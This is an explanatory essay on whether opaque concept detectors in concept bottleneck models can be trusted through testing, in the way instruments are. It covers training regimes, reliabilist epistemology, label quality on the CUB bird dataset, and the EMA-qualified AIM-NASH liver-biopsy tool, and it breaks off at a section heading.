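# Opaque concept detectors as trusted sensors in interpretable models

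## Concept detectors and the models built on them

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept detector takes a raw input, such as a photograph, an x-ray or an email, and labels each concept on a fixed list as present or absent. The list contains human concepts, such as a striped chest or a bone spur. A decision rule then turns those labels into the final prediction, such as the species of a bird or the severity of arthritis. The decision rule can be short enough to fit on an index card, but the detector is opaque, meaning that no person can follow its steps well enough to judge them directly.

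People build these models to see what a prediction is based on and to be able to challenge it. An opaque detector limits both, because people can't see how it identifies a concept.

### Why a readable rule needs concepts

Some data come in a form that a person can reason with. In a table of hospital patients, for example, each column is a fact about the patient, such as age or number of past strokes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls such data tabular and contrasts them with raw data (images, sound files, text), where a single pixel, bit or word is of no use on its own.

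A readable model for tabular data can be very short. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The full model predicts an arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant's lawyer could check the prediction by hand, notice a wrong birth date, or object to the use of age at all.

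A computer stores a colour photograph of 500 by 500 pixels as 750,000 numbers. An algorithm could in principle produce an equally short rule over those numbers, such as answering "sparrow" if pixel 112,340 is darker than one threshold and pixel 98,006 is greener than another. People could follow this rule but would learn nothing from it, because the same pixel can show a chest feather in one photograph and sky in the next. A short rule is informative only if its variables mean something, and Rudin notes in passing that although using few variables often makes a model easier to read, using few pixels does not help.

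Engineers used to supply the meaningful columns by writing functions that computed useful features from the raw input. A concept detector uses a learned network instead, and its output is in effect one row of a table: striped chest, yes; white throat, yes; crested head, no. But nobody wrote the function the network computes, and nobody can read it. There is a good reason to accept this on images, since neural networks currently do better on raw data than other methods. There is much less reason to accept it on tables, where Rudin and colleagues note that most algorithms perform about equally well and that plain logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, is often hard to beat.

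### A detector followed by a rule

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the architecture its name and its standard form. Write $x$ for the input, $g$ for the concept detector and $f$ for the decision rule. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The detector maps the input to a list of $k$ readings, one for each concept, and the rule uses only that list to make its prediction. The list is the bottleneck because the photograph can affect the prediction only through the readings.

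Researchers had built such models for face recognition and animal identification by 2009, but networks that predict the answer directly from pixels later overtook them in accuracy. In 2020, Koh and colleagues added a method that works for almost any neural network. The developer resizes one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and during training penalises each unit when its output differs from the human label for its concept. Each training example therefore needs an input, concept labels and a final label.

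In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a model to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow. A fixed neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and six simple classifiers turn that list into yes-or-no readings for six concepts. A logistic regression then decides the species from the six readings. The model got 81.4% of its test photographs right.

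As an example with invented weights, suppose the rule uses three concepts. It adds 2 points for a striped chest, adds 1 for a white throat and subtracts 2 for a warm-coloured eyebrow. It outputs "Savannah" if the total is above zero and "Le Conte's" otherwise. Given a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the detector returns the numbers in the second column below.

| Concept (weight) | Soft reading | Hard reading | Hard reading after a correction |
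|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest (+2) | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| White throat (+1) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow (−2) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Answer | Savannah | Le Conte's | Savannah |

A soft reading is meant as the probability that the concept is present, and the rule multiplies it directly by the weight. A hard reading is a yes or no, which the model gets by cutting the probability at one half. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines the two kinds this way, and adds that where concepts exclude one another, as wing colours might, a hard model keeps only the most probable. In the example, the choice between soft and hard readings decides the answer. The detector gave the stripes a probability below one half, which the soft rule counted as partial credit and the hard rule counted as a no.

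Soft readings thus carry more information, which usually improves accuracy. They also make leakage possible, meaning that the decision rule can use information in a reading beyond the concept itself. Some models go further and pass on the raw score, or logit, from which the network computes the probability. One of Koh and colleagues' bird models did this and got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the same design with probabilities.

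A concept intervention replaces a concept reading with a chosen value and reruns the decision rule to see how the final prediction changes. In the last column of the table, a birdwatcher has seen the stripes in the photograph and set "striped chest" to 1, which changes the prediction to Savannah.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, which differ in what the detector and the rule get to learn from each other.

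In independent training, the developer trains the detector to match the human concept labels and separately trains the rule on those same labels. The rule receives the detector's readings in place of the labels only when the model is in use.

Sequential training produces the same detector. The developer then freezes it and trains the rule on its readings, mistakes included.

Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

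$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $i$ runs over the training examples and $j$ over the concepts. $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong final answer, $L_{C_j}$ is the penalty for a wrong reading of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second matters against the first. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the concepts drop out and the model becomes an ordinary opaque network. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

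If the sparrow detector misses the stripes on a third of striped birds, an independently trained rule will make mistakes in use, because it was trained only on correct labels and puts full weight on stripes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, and as the drawback of independent training, the regime that keeps the readings closest to their human meaning. A sequentially trained rule can learn to give stripes less weight. Joint training can change the detector itself. If raising the "striped chest" reading for birds that otherwise look like Savannah sparrows improves the final answer, joint training favors raising it.

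How a detector was trained affects how it should be tested on its own before anyone relies on it. An independently or sequentially trained detector learns without the final labels, so a tester can simply measure how well it detects its concepts. A jointly trained detector also learns from those labels, so the tester needs to check what other information its outputs carry. Concept accuracy alone can't show this. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, the jointly trained detector got 3.1% of concepts wrong on average, slightly lower than the 3.4% for the others.

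The bottleneck does not always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested it on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, and on naming the species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 attributes. On the knees, where grades run from 0 to 3, the typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all three training regimes and 0.44 for a standard opaque network. On the birds, the bottleneck models were less accurate. The standard network got 17.5% of species wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%.

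Those results depend on a good list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the list is usually incomplete outside benchmark datasets, and gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". No rule over the remaining concepts can fully make up for the missing one. Models that get their concepts without human annotators still tend to perform worse than opaque networks.

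The architecture doesn't guarantee a readable rule either. The knee model's decision rule was itself a small neural network with three layers. The bird model's rule was linear, but a linear rule from 112 attributes to 200 species has 22,400 weights, which is more than anyone is likely to read. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees instead, and Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to avoid overloading the model's users. The case for trusting a tested detector is most interesting when the rule is readable, because the detector is then the only opaque part of the model.

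### The case for readable models, and an exception

Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can read, and stop using opaque models with explanations attached, for decisions that can badly damage a person's life, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment.

In this argument, such an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which 10% of the explanations to ignore. It may also match the outputs but misdescribe how the original computes them. For example, a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history will give outputs that correlate with race, and an imitation could reproduce many of them with a rule about race that the original does not contain.

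Rudin rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate, and calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in American courts. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on the Broward County data it is about as accurate as the three-line arrest rule above. This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is opaque due to its owner's secrecy, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably count as interpretable if published. The evidence is also strongest for tables with meaningful columns. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and reports that they come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

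The complaint about imitations does not apply to a concept bottleneck model with a simple rule, because the weights on stripes and throat are the computation itself, at least from the readings onward. But the model can still have the problem in another of Rudin's examples, a chest x-ray network that Zech and colleagues found had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image. The word indicated the type of x-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A detector for a concept such as "shadow on the lung" could go wrong in the same way, and the rule applied to its readings would still look sensible.

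Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, for completely reliable models whose explanations would be trivial, and for decisions that people can verify or modify afterwards. Their example of the last is segmentation of the heart's chambers, in which a network outlines each chamber on a scan. A cardiologist can see whether the outline follows the heart wall and redraw it where it does not, so how the network found the wall hardly matters. Rudin and colleagues do not extend these exceptions to self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because if the vision system caused a crash, there would be no explanation to give.

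As with that outline, users can check a concept reading without knowing anything about the network. A birdwatcher can check "striped chest" against the photograph, and a radiologist can check "bone spur" against the x-ray. If they do, the exception seems to cover the detector, but a reading reveals less than an outline. The outline shows exactly which pixels the network assigned to the chamber, whereas a reading of 0.9 shows nothing of what produced it. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, point out that a concept labelled "has stripes" may depend on the background, or on a texture that often occurs alongside stripes, and that a standard concept bottleneck model gives its users no direct way to find out. In their view, such a model is interpretable only if we assume that its concepts mean what their names suggest.

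Rudin and colleagues count the models of Koh and colleagues as interpretable, with some reservations about the concept layer. So even strong advocates of readable models have not treated an opaque detector as disqualifying. But if the detectors' names don't match what they detect, a person can follow every step of the arithmetic in the sparrow example and still be wrong about what the numbers stand for. It is therefore an open question whether a readable rule applied to the outputs of opaque detectors deserves the trust that people give to a readable model.

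## The argument that testing can stand in for understanding

A nurse who takes a temperature with a digital thermometer usually can't explain how the device turns heat into a number, and nobody thinks the nurse should stop using it. People can defend an opaque detector of striped chests or bone spurs in the same way. Step by step, the argument is:

1. People are right to rely on many instruments that they can't explain.
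2. They are right to do so because someone has tested those instruments and found them reliable under known conditions.
3. People can test a concept detector in the same way.
4. Therefore, a detector that passes such tests deserves the same reliance, and its opacity is no objection to using it.

The conclusion applies only to detectors that pass the test, and only under conditions like those tested. It also doesn't cover the rest of the model, which could have an excellent "striped chest" detector but a decision rule that uses it poorly.

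Critics have challenged all three premises, but most of the disagreement is about premise 2, which generalizes from an everyday fact about thermometers to a claim about what testing can do.

### Reliability as a source of justification

Premise 2 draws on process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In this theory, a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of seeing a barn. On a clear day, someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that they are seeing a barn without knowing how eyes work. In fog, the same eyes are less reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that their eyesight is reliable, as long as it is.

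*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people implicitly take this view of machine learning, and that this is how they reconcile its opacity with its wide adoption.

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán has since applied it to machine learning. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek, unlike Goldman, also require users to be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. This makes the theory more practical, because a detector's reliability doesn't help a hospital that can't tell whether the detector is reliable.

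Durán and Formanek accept four sources of such reasons. Developers can compare a program's answers with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation). They can run a robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core features of a model or an accident of how they built it. They can also cite past successes and failures with the same methods, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts the evidence into three broader kinds. The last column of the table below applies them to a bone-spur detector.

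| Kind of evidence | What it includes | Example for a bone-spur detector |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, validation, handling of errors | Its readings match those of radiologists on new x-rays |
| Scientific practice | The concepts and theories behind the system | Doctors agree on what a bone spur is and know that x-rays show it |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by other experts | Other hospitals repeat the tests and publish the results |

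All of this evidence is external to the algorithm, meaning that nobody has to trace how the network reached a particular output. Durán compares it with the evidence for a microscope. People trust microscopes partly because their makers applied the laws of optics, but also because trained observers use them and other scientists can accept or reject what the observers report.

Scientific practice is on the list because a high test score can mean very little. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell convicted or wanted people from people with no convictions. Given one photograph from each group, the network picked out the convicted or wanted person about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real pattern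 in the photographs. Durán still considers the original network unreliable, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted theory of crime gives a reason to expect a link with the distance between someone's eyes.

A detector for "untrustworthy applicant" would have this problem no matter how well it scored, but a "striped chest" detector doesn't, because the stripes are visible in the photograph. So the main defender of computational reliabilism does not accept accuracy alone as proof of reliability, and premise 2 is more plausible if "tested" includes these wider checks.

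Durán also warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

### The medical version

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that, if it is reliable, doctors can justifiably believe a dose is right without knowing how the system calculated it. Their formal definition compares two systems that have both just given correct results, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The reliable one is more likely to be right next time, which gives doctors a reason to believe its results.

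They also argue that explanations would not remove the need for testing. If a second program described how the dosing system works, the doctors would need a reason to believe that program, which might leave out important variables. Rudin makes a similar complaint about explanations that imitate opaque models, but concludes that people should build readable models instead. A concept bottleneck model with a readable rule draws on both positions, because users can understand the rule without a second program but rely on testing for the detector.

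Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They propose adding it to the list of reliability indicators, and at one point call it necessary though not sufficient. If some insight into a system's workings is necessary, testing can't fully replace it.

They are clearer about another limit: believing a result does not settle what to do about it. If a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors believe the system. In a concept bottleneck model, the weights in the decision rule settle part of this choice, because they determine how much each reading counts. Testing the detector provides no evidence that these weights are right.

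### Why a network may differ from a thermometer

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can justifiably rely on opaque networks, but denies that the justification is the same as for instruments. This is an objection to premise 2. In Duede's view, testing is only part of what justifies relying on an instrument, and trained networks lack the other part.

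Some instruments work through a physical process. A Geiger counter, for example, applies a voltage across a tube of inert gas. When radiation ionises an atom of the gas, it frees an electron, which knocks loose more electrons, and so on, until there is enough charge to detect. This happens every time, as long as the voltage is high enough.

People can rely on an instrument without understanding how it works. For a long time, users of mercury thermometers knew only that mercury's expansion closely matched temperature. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and Galileo kept improving telescopes although the optics of his time couldn't explain how the lenses magnified. Duede argues that these people needed good reason to think that a continuous physical process connected the instrument to what it measured. Once they had tested the conditions under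 which the instrument worked, they could expect it to behave the same way whenever those conditions held.

Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. For example, a computer can simulate a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). Nobody can solve the equations exactly, so the program approximates the motion in many small steps. People could in principle do these steps by hand, though they can't check them all in practice. Trust in the simulation is justified because mathematicians understand why the method works and when it applies.

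Duede argues that a trained network has neither kind of support. It is a mathematical function, so no physical process like the expansion of mercury guarantees its output. It is also a procedure whose individual operations people know: multiply by the weights, add, and pass the results to the next layer. But nobody can state the higher-level rule, if there is one, by which those operations pick out stripes, so nobody can work out from principles when the rule will fail.

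The remaining reason to trust the network is its test record. Developers test a network on examples kept out of training, and a high score is evidence of how it will perform on further examples from the same source. Duede gives two reasons why the score is weaker evidence of how it will perform in the world. In many fields, each unusual case is rare but together they are common, so even a large test set misses many of them. And networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use, a problem that researchers call underspecification. A given network may still be reliable, but developers cannot tell from its test record alone where it will fail.

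Duede also argues that people cannot trust a network the way they trust an expert. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because other mathematicians can check the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them.

If Duede is right about premise 2, premise 3 is doubtful too. Testers can compare a detector's readings with known values, as they would a thermometer's, but a good result would not justify as much confidence in the detector.

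Duede overstates the contrast with physical instruments. A detector connected to a camera is part of a causal chain in which the stripes affect the light, which affects the sensor, whose output determines the reading. Once the developer freezes the network, it is also at least as stable as mercury, since the same image file will normally get the same reading next year.

A more important difference is that many more things can affect a detector's reading. A thermometer's reading depends almost entirely on one quantity and changes smoothly with it, so someone who has checked it at 10 and 20 degrees can be confident about 15. A detector's reading can depend on all 750,000 numbers in a photograph. Two photographs that look alike to a person may get different readings, and no test set comes close to covering the possibilities. The "known conditions" of premise 2 are therefore much harder to establish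 for a detector than for a thermometer, whether or not a network counts as a physical instrument.

Computational reliabilists have a partial answer, because they ask for more than a record of successes. Testers can vary the inputs deliberately, and knowledge of the subject helps them guess which variations matter. This narrows down where a detector may fail, but it does not provide a principle for predicting the failures.

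Other critics doubt that evidence from outside the system can ever be enough. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that an account of an artefact's reliability can't leave out its internal features. Schmidt and Blatt want testers to have at least a list of the main design choices and the problems the developers foresee because, without it, testers would not know what kinds of error to look for. This demand doesn't rule out using an opaque detector, since its developers could supply such a list.

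### When people can check the readings

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes an exception that is important for concept detectors. If people can verify a network's outputs independently, its opacity is irrelevant to whether they should believe them. Duede distinguishes discovery from justification. If scientists get a hypothesis from a network and then establish it by other means, it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the network arrived at it. Opacity is a problem when the output is itself the claim and only examining the network's workings could justify it.

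Many concept readings qualify for the exception, including those for stripes and bone spurs. But a reading of "early disease", for example, doesn't qualify if no doctor can see anything wrong on the scan and no other test for the disease exists.

But it matters whether people check every reading or only a sample. If a radiologist confirms each reading before anyone acts on it, the radiologist's judgement justifies the belief and the detector's opacity is no longer a problem. The detector then saves less work, although confirming a reported bone spur may be quicker than searching the whole x-ray. If the radiologist checked only a test set last year, belief in today's reading depends on the detector's record, and Duede's objection applies in full.

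A readable rule can reduce how much a person has to check. In the sparrow example, where the throat counts for one point and the chest and eyebrow for two each, the hard readings gave a total of −1 and the answer "Le Conte's". If the throat reading is wrong, the correct total is −2 and the answer stays the same. If either the chest or the eyebrow reading is wrong, the correct total is 1 and the answer should be "Savannah". So a birdwatcher who confirms the chest and eyebrow readings can accept the model's answer without looking at the throat.

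### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another objection to premise 2 in a 2020 video talk. He argued that reliability can't depend only on how often a process gets things right, because some errors are bad enough to destroy confidence in the process by themselves. He called them statistically insignificant but serious errors, meaning they are too rare to noticeably change the success rate.

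Durán illustrates the problem with a face-recognition system that has an excellent record and then places the wrong person at a crime scene. Another example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its navigation software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. The software was reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked. One failure hardly changed the software's record, but it showed that the software was not reliable for Ariane 5.

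In reply, Durán sets out four conditions for deciding whether to keep, suspend or revise confidence in an algorithm after a serious error.

- **Bad luck.** Run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. If not, it may have been a random fault, and people can continue to regard the algorithm as reliable.
- **Changed conditions.** If a face-recognition system starts to fail because people are wearing masks, suspend confidence in it until the old conditions return or the developers adapt it.
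- **Better evidence.** If a better indicator of reliability becomes available and undermines the old one, adopt it. Anyone who judged the criminal-faces network by its facial measurements should switch to indicators based on theories of crime.
- **Missing evidence.** If nobody thought of the relevant check, let experts debate the output and override the earlier assessment. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a patient because it had counted prescriptions for the patient's pets. Doctors could have caught this by checking the patient's medical history.

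Rerunning a concept detector does little, because a frozen network normally gives the same reading for the same photograph and would repeat nearly all its errors. Suspending confidence under changed conditions is more useful, provided that someone recorded the original test conditions and notices the change. Durán's other two conditions help mainly after someone has found or suspected an error. He presents all four as rules about what to believe, leaves preventing errors mostly to engineers, and acknowledges that the rules probably don't cover every case. The rules also don't solve the problem that errors too rare to change a success rate may never turn up in a test.

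Durán also objects that Humphreys may be asking for more certainty than any theory can provide, and that the seriousness of an error depends on the context. The AI system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug worked well, but it makes patients more vulnerable to other viruses, which can be dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán would still call the system reliable for other patients.

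Schmidt and Blatt offer a more workable response, which is to require more reliability when an error would be more serious. In a well-known example they use, someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays seems to know it if a mistake would mean a small fine, but ought to check the opening hours if a mistake would be a disaster. Similarly, a "white throat" detector for hobbyists can be wrong fairly often, while a detector of fluid in the retina may need a separate and much stricter limit on missed cases. Premise 2 can then be kept if it is amended to require tests showing that the instrument is reliable enough for its purpose, with serious errors counted separately.

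Concept bottleneck models have an advantage here, because users can often spot gross errors in their readings. Anyone who sees "striped chest: no" next to a photograph of a heavily striped bird knows the reading is wrong. Someone who doesn't already know the bird gets no such warning when an ordinary network names the wrong species.

### Who answers for the instrument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives reason to doubt premise 1, at least for opaque networks. The nurse can't explain the thermometer, but its designers can, and the nurse is in effect trusting them.

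Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance. A climber who relies on a rope may be disappointed when it breaks, but only a person can betray the climber's trust. Scientists need this stronger kind of trust because they can't check all their colleagues' work, and they can have it because their colleagues are accountable. On the view Koskinen finds in this literature, scientists may use an instrument they don't understand as long as someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted. With many AI systems, nobody has that understanding, including the developers. Premise 1 would then be true of individual users but would not support relying on something nobody understands.

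Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that they fail to distinguish trust from reliance and ignore responsibility. Durán and Jongsma do discuss responsibility, pointing out that doctors operate MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for mistakes. But physicists and engineers understand MRI scanners, so the comparison fits Koskinen's view at least as well as theirs.

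The history of the telescope is harder to reconcile with that view. If the optics of Galileo's time couldn't explain how telescopes magnified, nobody had the understanding that Koskinen requires, yet astronomers had good grounds for using telescopes. The makers could still answer for their telescopes in a more limited way, by describing how they ground the lenses and what they saw when they tested the instruments. Similarly, the developer of a concept detector can answer for how it was tested, who labelled the test images and how often it was wrong.

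Koskinen would probably consider this incomplete, because building an instrument involves value judgements that someone should be responsible for. A developer can defend the decision to count a probability above one half as a yes, but nobody decided how the network would treat each faint or half-hidden stripe.

Schmidt and Blatt would give much of the responsibility to certifiers, independent institutions that assess systems against recognised standards so that other people can rely on their assessments. They also reject premise 3 if it means testing the detector by itself. They argue that the whole process that ends in a person's belief has to be reliable, including how that person interprets the output. Their example is a robot that maps radiation for police officers. The map currently shows radiation only from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misjudge the danger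 in a contaminated laboratory even if the software works as intended. A birdwatcher could likewise misread 0.9 for "striped chest" as certainty that the stripes are there, or as a measure of how bold they are. Certifiers would therefore have to specify what a reading means, who can use it and which inputs they tested the detector on.

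## Defining what the detector measures and where it may be used

To measure how often a "striped chest" detector is wrong, evaluators first have to decide what counts as a striped chest, whose judgement the detector should match, which photographs it is for, and which version they are testing. Each decision can change the measured error rate. If the labels are badly chosen, even a detector that doesn't use the chest can score well.

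### Two meanings of calibration

The comparison with a thermometer suggests that testers should calibrate a detector. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines calibration as a two-step operation done under specified conditions. First, someone establishes how the instrument's indications relate to the values that measurement standards provide, including the uncertainty of both. Then they use that relation to work out how to get a measurement result from an indication.

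Suppose a thermometer reads 21.5 degrees in a water bath that measures 20 degrees with a reference standard, and it reads 1.5 degrees too high across its whole range. Establishing this error calibrates the thermometer, even if nobody adjusts it. A nurse who subtracts 1.5 from the reading gets the right temperature, within the stated uncertainty.

Suppose a tester collects the photographs that a detector gave a reading of about 0.9 for "striped chest", and experts see stripes in 70% of them. A user can then take a reading of 0.9 to mean a 70% chance of stripes, as long as the conditions stay the same.

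In machine learning, "calibration" usually means probability calibration, where about 80% of the cases that a model gives a probability of 80% turn out positive. The detector in the example doesn't have this property, because its 0.9 should have been 0.7, but it is calibrated as an instrument, since the tester has worked out what its readings mean. Conversely, if 30% of the birds in a collection have stripes, a detector that returns 0.3 for every photograph has perfect probability calibration on that collection, but its readings don't distinguish striped birds from plain ones.

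For a concept detector, the measurement standard is the hard part of the metrologists' definition. A laboratory can buy a reference thermometer with a known uncertainty, but the only standard for a concept like "striped chest" is people's judgements, and testers have to measure the uncertainty of those judgements themselves.

### The definition and the reference standard

A good definition lets two annotators working separately give the same answer for most photographs. The phrase "striped chest" doesn't specify whether faint streaks count, where the chest ends, or what to answer when the bird has its back to the camera. An annotator who can answer only yes or no will guess when the bird is facing away, so the definition should allow "not visible" as an answer.

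Some concepts are harder to define. Besides the sparrow model, Bogani and colleagues built a model that classifies emails as legitimate or fraudulent using concepts such as "time pressure" and "problem alert". They acknowledge that deciding whether an email contains these concepts is partly subjective. They also renamed some features in their datasets to make them less ambiguous for study participants.

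Testers then need a reference standard, an independent source of truth for checking the detector's readings. This is usually a set of expert annotations, whose quality can vary a lot even within one dataset. In the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two expert readers graded the overall severity of arthritis, and a third settled the more important disagreements. Two readers also assessed joint space narrowing, but only one assessed each of the other concepts, including bone spurs, and only for people who had reached the usual threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier study and recorded these concepts as absent.

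In this dataset, "no bone spur" can mean that a radiologist looked and found none, or that nobody looked. If a detector correctly found a small spur in an unexamined knee, the evaluation would count it as a false positive.

### Species labels on bird photographs

The bird data have a more serious problem, which is that a photograph's labels may not match what it shows. The photographs come from CUB, the standard test for concept bottleneck models on images. For each photograph, one online worker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). These annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to every photograph of that species. If most photographs of Savannah sparrows were marked "striped chest", then all of them got that label, including any that show the bird from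 behind. Koh and colleagues also dropped attributes present in too few species, which left 112.

Later researchers mostly kept these labels. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that the original labels are too noisy and that the vote improves performance, but warns that voting can harm fairness in some cases. This could happen in medicine, where a majority vote among patients with the same diagnosis would erase the findings of anyone with an unusual form of the disease.

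*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. They disagree partly because the relevant part of the bird is often hidden, and partly because birds of one species can differ, for example between the sexes, and the vote removes those differences. The original annotations also contain plain mistakes, such as marks for the body and tail on a photograph that shows only the head.

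This changes what the accuracy figures for these detectors mean. A detector that reported exactly what the annotators saw in each photograph would get about 82% of the species labels right. The detectors of Koh and colleagues got about 97% right. Saralajew and colleagues explain that a detector can score far above 82% only if it picks up cues to the species and reports the concepts typical of it, whether or not they are visible. In the extreme case, a network that always recognised the species could get 100% by looking up that species' labels, without any evidence about the individual concepts. The model would then infer the concepts from the species they are supposed to explain.

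Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, and a detector could be right where an annotator was wrong, so the 82% is not a firm ceiling. But when Saralajew and colleagues kept only the annotations with the highest certainty, agreement rose to just about 84%.

For more direct evidence, they built a detector that computes each reading from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, to see which part of the photograph produced it. They checked only cases where the relevant body part was visible. When the detector was trained on species labels, the patch was close to the right place for 80% of head readings but only 18% of body readings. When it was trained on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is very useful for telling species apart, so the detector had apparently learned to use it as a stand-in for the rest of the bird.

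Saralajew and colleagues found that a standard jointly trained model got about 95% of concepts right when trained and tested on species labels, and about 80% with photograph labels. Neither figure is a good estimate of how well the model detects concepts, because it can get species labels right by guessing from the species, and photograph labels include the mistakes of a single annotator. A better standard would use labels from several people who each label every photograph separately, with a rule for settling their disagreements. This is expensive for 112 concepts, but much cheaper for the six in the sparrow model.

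### AIM-NASH and its three grades

Regulators have already accepted one opaque detector, AIM-NASH, based on this kind of testing. It grades liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (called NASH until recently), a disease in which a build-up of fat leads to inflammation and scarring. Pathologists normally grade these biopsies by eye and often disagree.

The evidence is in the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the agency's first such opinion on an AI tool. An EMA committee adopted the opinion on 27 February 2025, and the tool's developer, PathAI (2025), announced it on 20 March. According to EMA's announcement, qualification means that the committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications.

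AIM-NASH has much the same structure as a concept bottleneck model. Opaque networks grade three features of the tissue:

- steatosis, or fat in the liver cells, from 0 to 3
- lobular inflammation, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2

The activity score is the sum of the feature grades, from 0 to 8. The tool also grades fibrosis (scarring) from 0 to 4, but this grade is not included in the score. Trials commonly admit patients with an activity score of at least 4 and at least one point for each feature, so someone with grades of 2, 1 and 1 qualifies. If the tool missed the ballooning, the total would be 3 and the same person would be turned away. Anyone can check the addition, but whether the grades are right remains an open question.

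The tool grades a slide in two stages. One set of networks assigns each pixel of the scanned slide to a type of tissue or damage. A second set, graph neural networks, which work on linked points, turns the resulting map into grades. For the first stage, 76 pathologists supplied 116,346 annotations (EMA's announcement gives 59 pathologists). PathAI reviewed a sample of each annotator's early work, and if someone often misidentified a feature, it discarded all of that person's annotations for the feature. For the second stage, ten liver pathologists graded whole slides. Some pathologists tend to grade higher than others, so the network estimated each one's bias during training, and the finished tool leaves those biases out.

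### How PathAI tested the grades

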